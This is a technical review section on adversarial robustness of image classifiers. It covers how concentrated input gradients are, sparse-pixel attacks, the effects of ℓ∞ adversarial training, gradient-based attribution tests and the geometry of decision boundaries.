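*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) calculates top 1% and top 5% shares for the perturbations that ℓ1 attacks produce, not for gradients, but its main experiment is still useful indirect evidence. The experiment kept the ℓ1 limit on the total change but also capped the change to any one coordinate, which forces the attacker to change more coordinates. In all 18 combinations of attack, standard model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or tighter left the attack with at least 95% of its original success rate.

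One attack on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 was limited to a total change of 20. Adding a cap of 4/255 per coordinate, which forces the attacker to change at least 1,275 coordinates to use the full 20, lowered the attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. If a few dozen coordinates had held most of the sensitivity, the success rate should have fallen much further. But the result doesn't show that the slopes are equal. If they followed a Laplace distribution, the capped attack would keep about 60% of the uncapped attack's first-order gain, which could still be enough to fool the model on most images.

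An attack works under a cap only if the attacker accounts for the cap when computing the perturbation. One attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 91.9% of the time when Shirian and colleagues reran it under the cap, but only 3.8% of the time when they clipped its finished perturbations instead. The coordinates a perturbation uses can therefore be essential to it, even though the attacker could have chosen others.

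### Averages by pixel position

A gradient can be spread across many pixels in every image and still be largest at the same positions each time. In *Where to Be Adversarial Perturbations Added?*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2019) looked for such positions in three standard ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. For each pixel position, they averaged the absolute gradient of the loss over many images and the three colour channels.

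They then tested whether this average predicts which positions are vulnerable. They attacked each validation image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the perturbation within a limit, here 0.031, or about 8/255. They applied the perturbation only at the positions with the highest average slopes, or only at those with the lowest. For the same number of pixels, perturbing the high-slope positions did more damage to all three networks. Part of the gap may arise because PGD follows the gradient, so it can also make larger changes at high-slope positions.

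The experiment shows that position matters, but it doesn't show that a few positions account for most of the sensitivity. Hwang and colleagues compared sets of positions covering a given percentage of the image. Their averages also don't describe the gradient of any single image, because averaging over many photographs largely removes the large gradients specific to one photograph, such as those along an animal's outline.

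The network's connections seem to determine which positions are steep. In a second experiment, Hwang and colleagues placed a small network in front of each classifier to rebuild the image from one pixel in every 2×2 block, then mixed the rebuilt image with the original in varying proportions. They measured the overlap between the steepest quarter of positions and the chosen pixels as the shared positions divided by all positions in either set. With no rebuilt image in the mix, the overlap was 12.5% to 14.3%, compared with 14.3% expected for two random quarters of an image. When the rebuilt image made up 40% of the mix, the overlap was 93% to 95%, while accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. A designer can move the steep positions almost anywhere with little effect on accuracy on ordinary images.

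### What changes after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes gradients much smaller. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, measured on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Swin-B and Swin-L in the table are vision transformers of two sizes.

| Architecture | Mean ℓ1 norm, standard | Mean ℓ1 norm, adversarially trained | Ratio |
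|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 53 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 104 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 71 |

This difference in size makes counts of near-zero slopes misleading. If the slopes of both ResNet-50 models followed Laplace distributions with the average sizes in the table, the two distributions would have the same shape. Yet about 5% of the standard model's slopes would be smaller than 0.001 in size, compared with 93% of the adversarially trained model's.

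Comparing two robust models avoids most of this problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues plotted histograms of absolute loss slopes over 1,000 validation images for two robust Swin transformers. One was adversarially trained, and they had trained the other only on ordinary images, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of its loss gradient. The adversarially trained model had more slopes that were extremely small, even though its average slope was slightly larger. Its histogram had a bump between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹, where the other model's had already tapered off.

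Almost all of the difference came from the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this may be related to green's special role in image coding, for instance in the colour filters of camera sensors, but they couldn't test the idea without unprocessed sensor data. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered both ordinary and robust accuracy.

These histograms are weak evidence about concentration. An ℓ1 norm of 37 over 150,528 coordinates gives an average slope of about 0.00025. Slopes near 10⁻⁹ are more than a hundred thousand times smaller, so they add almost nothing to the norm, and moving them closer to zero hardly changes the steepest coordinates' share of it. The histograms also combine slopes from all the images. The adversarially trained model's gradient norms fell into two groups, with misclassified images concentrated at the high end, so some of the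 tiny slopes may come from images whose whole gradient is small. However, differences in scale between images can't easily explain the green channel, because they should affect all three channels alike.

Adversarial training also changes which pixels have large loss gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there, both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was −0.44 for a standard Swin transformer and +0.57 for both robust ones. The standard model's gradient tends to be largest in flat regions such as sky, while the robust models' gradients tend to be largest along outlines. Edges usually cover less than half of a photograph, so this shift alone could concentrate the gradient in fewer pixels.

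The shift may also contribute to robustness. Training a model to align its class-score gradients with image edges, without directly penalizing their size, gave 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training.

Bhusal and colleagues provide clearer evidence of a change in shape, because the Gini index doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size. The index rose by about 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but by only 0.02 on ImageNette. Weaker training may explain the smaller rise on ImageNette, where they limited perturbations to 1/255. The limit on the other two datasets was 0.1, about three times the common 8/255. The datasets and networks also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training changed the index by no more than 0.01.

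*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reached the same conclusion with a different kind of map, Integrated Gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, then multiplies each coordinate's average by that coordinate's change from the baseline. The maps of adversarially trained models were much sparser than those of standard models, including standard models trained with an ℓ1 penalty.

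Integrated Gradients can make a classifier's sensitivity look more concentrated than it is, because a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline however large its gradient. Most Fashion-MNIST images have large black backgrounds, which probably explains why Bhusal and colleagues found an index of 0.77 for a standard Fashion-MNIST model with this method but 0.54 with the plain gradient.

### Why ℓ∞ training favours sparse gradients

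Lunk and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why training against ℓ∞ attacks should make gradients sparser. The argument has four steps.

1. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst image within ε of each training image. That loss is the ordinary loss plus whatever the attacker can add.
2. Under a small ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can add about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on that norm.
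3. Many different classifiers can be equally accurate, particularly where the data leave the right answer open. As ε shrinks, the penalty becomes too weak to justify giving up accuracy, but it can still decide between equally accurate classifiers.
4. Among these, training selects one whose gradients have a small average ℓ1 norm. Such a penalty tends to favour a few large slopes over many small ones.

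The theorem makes this precise for two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. It lets the numbers of training images and hidden units grow while ε and the strength of weight decay (the usual penalty on squared weights) shrink in proportion to each other. The best networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss that also minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α · complexity(f).

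Here f(x) is the network's score, ∇f(x) is its input gradient, and α is the ratio of the weight-decay strength to ε. The complexity of f is half the smallest sum of squared weights among two-layer networks that compute f.

The proof subtracts the lowest possible loss from the training objective and divides the result by ε. As ε shrinks, this value becomes very large for any classifier that is worse than optimal, so only the optimal ones remain, and the two penalties determine which of those is selected. This works only if ε shrinks more slowly than the random error from the limited number of training images. With n images and n hidden units, setting both ε and the weight-decay strength to n^(−1/3) meets this condition.

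A linear classifier shows why the choice of norm matters. Its gradient equals its weights w at every input, so the two penalties become ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in pixel A and by 0.5 in pixel B, and the classifier must separate their scores by 1.

| Weights on A and B | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

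The ℓ1 norm is smallest when the classifier ignores pixel B, while the ℓ2 norm is smallest when it uses both pixels in proportion to how informative they are. With the combined penalty, ignoring B is best when α is at most 1. Above 1, weight decay starts to spread the weight over both pixels.

The same example shows a limit to how sparse the gradient should become. If A and B were equally informative, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would have the same ℓ1 norm, but weight decay would penalise the even split less. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly interchangeable. The penalty should therefore shift weight from uninformative regions to informative ones, but it should do little to concentrate it on a single pixel within a region.

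In a non-linear network the gradient varies from image to image, and the penalty applies to its average. The penalty therefore favours networks whose gradient is zero around many images and sparse around the rest. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, including a central square where both labels are equally likely and every boundary is equally good. Standard training produced a tangled boundary through the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a simple boundary with segments parallel to the axes, so the gradient there depended mostly on one coordinate at a time. Training against ℓ2 attacks also produced a simple boundary, but it was roughly diagonal.

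The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it describes the best possible networks, which training may not find. It also concerns a variant of adversarial training that penalises how far an attacker can move the network's score, rather than how far the attacker can raise the loss. The variant is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training for some loss functions but not for cross-entropy, which most classifiers use. In experiments with cross-entropy, the two methods gave similar results. For the frog and ship networks, ordinary adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20, and the variant raised it to 0.22. Both values are close to the value for Gaussian slopes, so the gradients were still not sparse after training.

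For the main experiments, which used deeper networks, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ perturbation limits, using five random seeds for each. They also examined existing ImageNet ResNet50 models trained with different limits. They computed gradients of the networks' class scores rather than the loss. On both datasets, models trained with larger limits had gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and a higher Hoyer sparsity. Results barely differed between seeds. Even models trained with small limits had sparser gradients than standard models, while being about as accurate on ordinary images. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

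The theorem concerns the limit as ε shrinks to zero, so it doesn't directly predict that a larger ε will give sparser gradients. The trend is still consistent with the theorem, because the CIFAR-10 experiments kept weight decay fixed, so a larger ε meant a smaller α and more weight on the ℓ1 norm.

Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 support the explanation. Changing the strength of weight decay in standard training had very little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 limit made the networks more robust and their gradients smaller, but it didn't raise Hoyer sparsity, which fell as the limit increased. Gradient sparsity therefore depends on the kind of attack used in training, as the theory predicts, and doesn't automatically follow from robustness or smaller gradients.

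The histograms from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fit the theory less well. Their model with an explicit ℓ1 penalty had fewer extremely small slopes than the adversarially trained one. If the ℓ1 penalty were the whole explanation, the explicitly penalised model should have had at least as many. But slopes that small hardly affect the total, so the result is only weak evidence for a factor besides the ℓ1 penalty.

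### Kurtosis during sparse attacks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the November 2026 study of k-pixel attacks, has the most detailed comparison across robust models. For 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models, its table gives the kurtosis of the pixel scores and a measure of how often the search proposes the highest-scoring pixels.

| Images | Training | Kurtosis of pixel scores | Share of search proposals in the top 1% of pixels |
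|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard, ResNet-50 | 55 | 5.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, two ResNet-50 models | 303 and 250 | 18.5% and 21.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 410 | 24.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, XCiT transformer | 128 | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 20 | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, five models | 19 to 31 | 3.8% to 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, four models | 11 to 14 | 3.2% to 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse attacks, two models | 14 and 22 | 3.5% and 4.2% |

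These numbers come from scores that reflect both each pixel's gradient and how much room the pixel has left to change. The search had already altered several pixels of each image, and the sample includes only images that the model still classified correctly. Standard models fail quickly under this attack, so their figures probably come from unusually resistant images.

The last column shows the share of the search's proposals that fall on the highest-scoring 1% of pixels, which is different from the missing top 1% share. The search draws each pixel with a probability proportional to e^(z/4), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. A pixel 40 standard deviations above the average is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, although its score is far less than 22,000 times as large. With a steeper weighting, e^(z/2), the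 search would effectively choose between only two of about 50,000 pixels on the three robust ImageNet convolutional networks. This concentration comes from the exponential weighting and doesn't mean that two pixels hold most of the sensitivity.

A single extreme pixel could account for the high kurtosis on ImageNet. In an image of 50,176 pixels, one pixel about 67 standard deviations above the mean is enough to produce a kurtosis of about 400. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, that pixel contributes only about 0.3% of the total score.

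The proposal figures still allow a rough estimate of how much of the total score falls in the top 1% of pixels. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, 3.2% of proposals would fall on the top 1% of pixels, and the steeper weighting would give an effective number of about 739 pixels out of 1,004. The four ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models had 3.2% to 3.4% of proposals on those pixels and effective numbers of 718 to 739. Their scores are therefore close to exponential, which would put about 5.6% of the total score in the top 1% of pixels. The standard CIFAR-10 model had an effective number of 625, and a gamma distribution fitted to that figure gives a top 1% share of about 8%. The top 1% of pixels therefore seem to hold only a small part of a CIFAR-10 model's total score, even in the middle of an attack.

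### Where the studies agree

The table compares the studies that looked at the effect of ℓ∞ adversarial training.

| Study | What was differentiated | Images | Measure | After ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Loss | ImageNet | Histogram | More tiny slopes than in a gradient-penalised model |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Predicted class's score | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNette | Gini index | Clear rise on two, slight rise on ImageNette |
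| Lunk and colleagues | Class score | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Hoyer sparsity, thresholded count | Rises with the training limit |
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Margin | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, partly attacked | Kurtosis of pixel scores | Large rise on ImageNet, unclear on CIFAR-10 |

The studies agree on the direction of the change for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the kurtosis figures seem not to fit, partly because they come from different architectures. The standard model's kurtosis of 20 is within the range for ℓ∞-trained models, but the ℓ∞-trained model with a kurtosis of 19 is a transformer, and the study has no standard transformer to compare it with. The standard model is a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of the residual network. With the same architecture, the ℓ∞-trained model has a kurtosis of 28 and the ℓ2-trained model has 11. Kurtosis is therefore higher after ℓ∞ training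 but not after ℓ2 training, as in the Hoyer results, though this comparison includes only one model of each kind.

The rise from 20 to 28 is still much smaller than the fivefold rise for ImageNet ResNet-50 models, but kurtosis can rise only slightly while other measures change a lot. For example, if the scores follow an exponential distribution and training then sets half of them to zero, the Gini index rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the top 1% share from 5.6% to 9.8%, while kurtosis rises only from 9 to 13. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 may mainly shrink the gradients at unimportant pixels toward zero, whereas on ImageNet it may also leave a few extremely large gradients. Nobody has tested this by applying all the measures to the same gradients.

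The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues give mixed evidence on robust models. Against ℓ∞-trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one attack kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested, which would be expected if fewer coordinates could replace the steepest ones. A second attack kept 95% with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The two attacks' results differ too much to support a firm conclusion about the models.

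Adversarial training seems to reduce the steepest slopes as well as the rest, so a robust model's more concentrated gradient doesn't mean that its steepest pixels are more dangerous. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 norm of 3,013 for the loss gradient of the standard ImageNet ResNet-50. If its slopes follow a Laplace distribution, the steepest 1% of coordinates account for about 170 of that, roughly three times the ℓ1 norm of the adversarially trained model's entire gradient. The exact ratio means little, because loss gradients depend partly on how confident a model is.

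## Whether the pixels with the largest gradients matter most when changed

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but a sparse attack often moves a pixel across most of its range. A pixel with a large gradient is a good target for such an attack only if the gradient stays large as the pixel changes, and measurements suggest that it often doesn't.

### From a slope to a full-range change

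Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, express the effect of setting one input to zero as the input's value multiplied by the average slope between that value and zero. The first-order prediction uses the slope at the original value instead. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the resulting error for one pixel is at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ bounds how fast the pixel's slopes can change.

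1. Move the pixel's colour in a straight line from its old value to its new one, a total change of v. Let t be the fraction of the way covered.
2. At the start, the margin changes at the rate g·v, where g holds the pixel's C slopes. If the slopes stayed fixed, the total change would be g·v, which is the first-order prediction.
3. By fraction t, the colour has moved a distance t‖v‖₂, so the slopes have changed by at most λt‖v‖₂. The rate can therefore differ from g·v by at most λt‖v‖₂².
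4. The average of t along the way is ½, so the total error is at most λ‖v‖₂²/2. No channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖₂² is at most C.

The limit is 1.5λ for a colour pixel and a quarter of that for a mid-grey pixel, whose channels can each change by only half their range.

An example with one greyscale pixel shows how the prediction fails. Suppose the slope of the margin rises steadily from −0.2 to 0.3 as the pixel brightens from black to white. Brightening the black pixel by a fraction t of the full range then changes the margin by −0.2t + 0.25t².

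| Brightening | Predicted change in the margin | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −0.0063 | −0.0060 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1 (black to white) | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The gradient's prediction is accurate to about 4% for a dense attack at 8/255. For a full-range change, it has the wrong sign, so an attacker who relies on it makes misclassification less likely.

The bound guarantees that the gradient ranks two pixels correctly only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their error limits. In ReLU networks the slopes change in jumps, so λ describes them only roughly. The paper measures the errors directly instead of estimating λ.

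### Predicted and actual effects in 17 models

The measurements, from November 2026, cover 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. For each model, a simplified version of the GRS attack searched for a sparse perturbation and stopped before step 100 or step 1,000. The images came from the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set, and none were used in the final evaluation. At each stopping point, the experimenters took 64 images that the model still classified correctly. They changed each untouched pixel in turn to the extreme colour that the gradient favoured, ran the model, and compared the true change in the margin with the predicted one. They also restored each changed pixel in turn to its original colour.

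The table gives the results before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. The second column compares sizes, and the next two compare rankings. The last column shows how often the favoured colour was the best of the eight extreme colours. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Models | Size of the effect, new pixel | Ranking of new pixels | Ranking of pixels to restore | Best colour chosen |
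|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, five ℓ∞-trained | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 26% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, four ℓ2-trained | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 30% to 36% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained on sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
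| ImageNet, four ℓ∞-trained | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

The highest size correlation was 0.28, so the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. On both standard models, pixels with larger predicted gains tended to do slightly worse. The two models trained on sparse attacks had learned to resist an attack that follows the gradient, and the gradient was misleading on them.

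The next table ranks untouched pixels by predicted gain and gives averages over groups of them to show what happens at the top of the ranking. The top 0.1% is about 50 pixels on ImageNet and one pixel on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Top 0.1%, predicted | Top 0.1%, actual | Lowest group, predicted | Lowest group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
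| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18 | −0.461 | −0.072 | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 | −0.564 | −0.110 | −0.049 | −0.013 |

On the two ImageNet models, changing the pixels with the largest gradients raised the margin on average, although these changes should have helped the attacker most. These pixels may still have unusually large effects, in a direction that can't be predicted from the gradient. We can't tell from the averages, because positive and negative effects cancel within each group of pixels.

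On the two CIFAR-10 models, the pixel with the largest gradient was a good target. Changing it lowered the ℓ2-trained model's margin by 0.110, about eight times the average for the group with the smallest gradients, although the predicted drop was five times too large. Gradients can therefore be useful for picking out the top pixels even when the correlation across all pixels is weak.

### Restoring pixels and choosing colours

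On ImageNet, the gradient was a much better guide to which changed pixel could be restored to its original value with little harm to the attack. On the four robust ImageNet models, the attack lost 35% to 37% less margin when the choice strongly favoured pixels with the smallest estimated contributions than when the pixel was chosen at random. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the same method reduced the loss by only 3%.

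Restoring a pixel can be as large a change as altering one, so the error bound doesn't explain the difference. The difference may arise because the changed pixels vary more in how much they matter. Some changes are left over from the random start, while the search kept others because they lowered the loss. Most untouched pixels have effects close to zero, which makes them hard to rank.

The gradients' signs are also more useful than their sizes. With pixels chosen at random, the search accepted changes to the colour favoured by the signs 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as changes to a random extreme colour on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models trained with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits. On ImageNet, it accepted them only 6% to 22% more often. Choosing a colour requires three correct signs at one pixel, while choosing a location requires comparing thousands of pixels, each with its own error.

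Interactions between pixels don't seem to cause the poor predictions. When the attack swapped pixels, adding one and restoring another, the combined effect was close to the sum of the two separate effects. This held on the two standard models and on the other 15, where the correlations were 0.98 or more. More likely, the response to changing each pixel is too nonlinear for its initial gradient to predict the result. The test covered only these pairs, so it doesn't rule out interactions within larger groups.

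### Images that survive the search

All these correlations come from images that the search had failed to break. A search that favours pixels with large gradients quickly breaks the images where gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel well, so the remaining images are disproportionately those where gradients predict it poorly. Similarly, within a single image, the search has probably used many of the pixels whose predicted gains were real by step 1,000, and some of the pixels still ranked highest may be there only because their predicted gains are wrong.

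The gradient became less useful as the search went on. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares how often gradient-guided swaps and random swaps improved the attack. Before step 100, guided swaps succeeded 1.2 to 2.2 times as often on the three robust ImageNet convolutional networks. Before step 1,000, they succeeded 0.5 to 0.8 times as often. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.0. The paper reports no correlations for unaltered images, where they would probably be higher.

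The attack in *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check because it ranks pixels by the size of their gradient on the original image. It then works down the list, testing extreme values for each pixel. The November 2026 comparison restricted this attack to the pixels at the top of the list. With the top five, the standard model still classified 61.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 6.0% under GRS. With the top 50 on ImageNet, the figures were 42.2% and 3.3%. Changing the pixels with the largest gradients was therefore enough in many cases, but there was usually a better set. The comparison didn't test randomly chosen pixels, so it doesn't show how much the gradient ranking helped.

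In *Beyond Explainability*, Kumar, Ben Daya and colleagues (2019) reported that the one-pixel attack took far fewer search rounds when it started at sensitive pixels. They found these pixels with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. When they attacked SqueezeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10, the average number of rounds fell from about 36 to 2.4.

That comparison may not be fair. Judging from the total and average running times, the first average covers 100 images and the second only about 65. If the other 35 were failed searches that ran for 100 rounds, the limit that Su and colleagues used, they would explain nearly all of the difference. A more believable estimate of the benefit comes from a set of ImageNet-type photographs, where the two averages cover similar numbers of images. The search needed 7.3 rounds there instead of 9.5, which is a modest improvement.

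### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers who use gradients to explain a model's decisions had earlier asked whether large gradients mark the pixels that the model relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by removing pixels and retraining.

They ranked each image's coordinates by gradient size and made two new datasets. One kept only a top share of the coordinates, the other kept an equal share from the bottom, and both set the rest to zero. They then trained a new network on each dataset and compared the accuracies. Retraining was necessary because an ordinary network has not been trained on images full of zeros, so its errors might come from the images' unfamiliar appearance instead of the lost information. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top share should be more accurate.

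For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it did worse whenever the share was below 40%. Small standard networks passed the test on photographs of house numbers but did no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarially trained networks passed on all four datasets, and training with larger perturbations widened the gap in accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then built images in which they knew where the information was. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 placed at random in the top or bottom half, and an uninformative pattern in the other half. Standard networks had large gradients in both halves, even though blanking the uninformative half almost never changed their predictions. When the digit was always in the top half, only that half had large gradients. They use the term *feature leakage* for when an image's gradient highlights places where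 the informative feature appears in other images.

They also proved that it can occur in a simplified setting, where each input has many blocks and the signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. In this setting, a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin while having equally large gradients in every block of the first half and zero gradients in the second half.

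Feature leakage makes a gradient a poor explanation, but the gradient may still be useful to an attacker. An empty block contains no information about the image's class, yet the network would respond to a false signal added there. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two investments, one of $100,000 that returns 1.05 times its value and one of $1,000 that returns ten times its value. The first contributes far more to the total, but an extra dollar adds more in the second. The second has the larger gradient, and an attacker making small changes would look for inputs like it.

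A weakness of the removal test is that the retrained network can learn to recognise the class from the pattern of removed pixels, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) addresses this by separating the information in the pixel values from that in the pattern. Its method, ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels and needs no retraining.

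Later tests with ROAD don't reproduce the sharp contrast between standard and robust models. Bhusal and colleagues scored plain gradients by how much the model's performance dropped when they removed the highest-ranked pixels. Adversarial training raised the score only from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) also concludes that robustness alone isn't enough to suppress feature leakage.

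Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD. On a vision transformer, the correct class retained an average probability of 14% when SmoothGrad ranked the pixels and 74% when they were chosen by a mask optimised to preserve the answer. In a separate test on a smaller transformer, it retained 52% with a random 10% of the pixels and 28% with the 10% ranked highest by Integrated Gradients. Gaps between evenly scattered pixels are easy to fill, so such tests partly measure how the chosen pixels are arranged, and the random result doesn't show that all pixels are equally informative.

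Another test requires neither retraining nor selecting unbroken images. Ancona and colleagues set random groups of pixels to zero and correlated the drop in the class score with the sum of the pixels' importance scores. When *Restricting the Flow* (2020) applied this test to two standard ImageNet networks, the correlations were at most about 0.1 for every scoring method. They rose to about 0.3 with 8×8 squares instead of single pixels. The low single-pixel correlations suggest that selecting unbroken images isn't the only reason for the weak correlations of November 2026, although this test zeroed many pixels at once and didn't choose their new colours.

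### What a heavy-tailed gradient can show

When a few pixels have very large gradients, a sufficiently faint attack gets much of its effect from them, because the gradients change little over such small distances. Those pixels may not matter most when changed across their full range. The robust ImageNet convolutional networks had the highest gradient kurtosis, but on the two with group averages, changing the pixels with the largest gradients had the opposite of the intended effect on average. Some of the heaviest tails may therefore come from gradients that are large only over a short distance.

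A direct test would change every pixel of an unaltered image, one at a time, and record the effect of each change. The distribution of these effects would show whether a few pixels stand out, without relying on the gradient or on images that had survived an earlier search. The first stage of Croce and Hein's CornerSearch already makes these measurements, but only to choose pixels for an attack.

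## What spread or concentrated gradients say about decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of images where a classifier's two highest scores tie and its answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial perturbation must move an image across this boundary, so the smallest successful perturbation is as large as the image's distance to the boundary. That distance depends on how size is measured, and the difference between measures depends on whether the gradient is spread across many pixels or concentrated in a few.

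### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the margin m changes at a constant rate in every direction, so that the boundary is flat. An attacker reaches it with any change δ for which g·δ = −m, where g is the gradient of the margin. The best change of ℓp size ε lowers the margin by ε‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is again the dual norm. The smallest ε that brings the margin to zero is therefore

ℓp distance = m / ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

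With a margin of 0.45 and a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5), the boundary is 0.10 away in ℓ∞, 0.14 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ1. If there are several wrong classes, each has its own boundary, and the relevant distance is to the nearest one.

The ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, the square root of the effective number of coordinates in the gradient g. For a given ℓ2 distance, the boundary is closer in ℓ∞ when the gradient is spread more evenly.

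### Axis-aligned and oblique boundaries

The gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If only one coordinate has a non-zero slope, the boundary is perpendicular to that coordinate's axis, and changing any other coordinate moves the image parallel to the boundary. If all the slopes are equal in size, the boundary meets every axis at the same angle, and changing any coordinate in the right direction moves the image a little closer to the boundary.

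Suppose an axis-aligned boundary and an oblique one each lie at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a 32×32 colour image, with d = 3,072. To cross the axis-aligned boundary, an attacker has to change a single colour value by half its range, so the ℓ∞ distance is also 0.5. For the oblique boundary, ‖g‖₁ is √3,072, or 55.4, times ‖g‖₂, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or 2.3 of the 255 grey levels.

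The table also includes the shapes in between. Its last column shows how many coordinates an attacker must change if each can move by half its range.

| Gradient | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance, in grey levels | Coordinates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-zero slope (axis-aligned) | 0.5 | 127.5 | 1 |
| 1% equal in size, the rest zero | 0.5 | 23 | 6 |
| Laplace | 0.5 | 3.3 | about 12 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 2.9 | about 18 |
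| All equal in size (fully oblique) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 56 |

A spread gradient means the boundary is oblique to the pixel axes, so it can be very close in ℓ∞ while still moderately far in ℓ2. Concentrating the gradient in fewer pixels moves the boundary farther away for dense attacks and closer for sparse ones. ℓ∞ training has the same effect because it favours axis-parallel boundaries, although it also increases the distance overall.

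Real decision boundaries often lie much closer to an image than 0.5. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changed a network's answer on each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For a standard ResNet-50, the shortest they found had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.1 for 46 images and at most 0.25 for 98. For the adversarially trained version, the length was at most 0.5 for only 28 images and at most 1 for 60.

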